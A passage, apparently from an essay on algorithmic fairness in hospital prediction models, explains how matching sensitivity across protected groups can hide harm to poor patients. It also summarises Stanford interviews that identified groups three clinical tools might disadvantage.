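Sensitivity is now 40% in both the protected and the unprotected group, so the hospital satisfies equal opportunity. But the model no longer detects any cases among poor unprotected patients, although it had previously worked no better for them than for protected patients. An audit by race would not reveal this. A rule against withholding correct alerts would have protected these patients even if no one had identified them as a group.

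Adding income to the list of protected traits would help in this case, but it would still leave out other groups. Mahamadou and colleagues studied three tools at Stanford Health Care, which predicted whether a repeat blood test was worth doing, who might have a rare heart condition, and who was likely to be readmitted. They asked patients, clinicians and developers which people each tool might be more likely to harm. The answers pointed to eleven groups, most defined by socioeconomic or clinical characteristics. The groups at risk also differ between countries. Caste may matter in South Asia, and language or the divide between town and country in parts of Africa. The Stanford interviews covered a single health system and don't prove that a model serves any of these groups badly, but they can help a hospital decide which groups to check.
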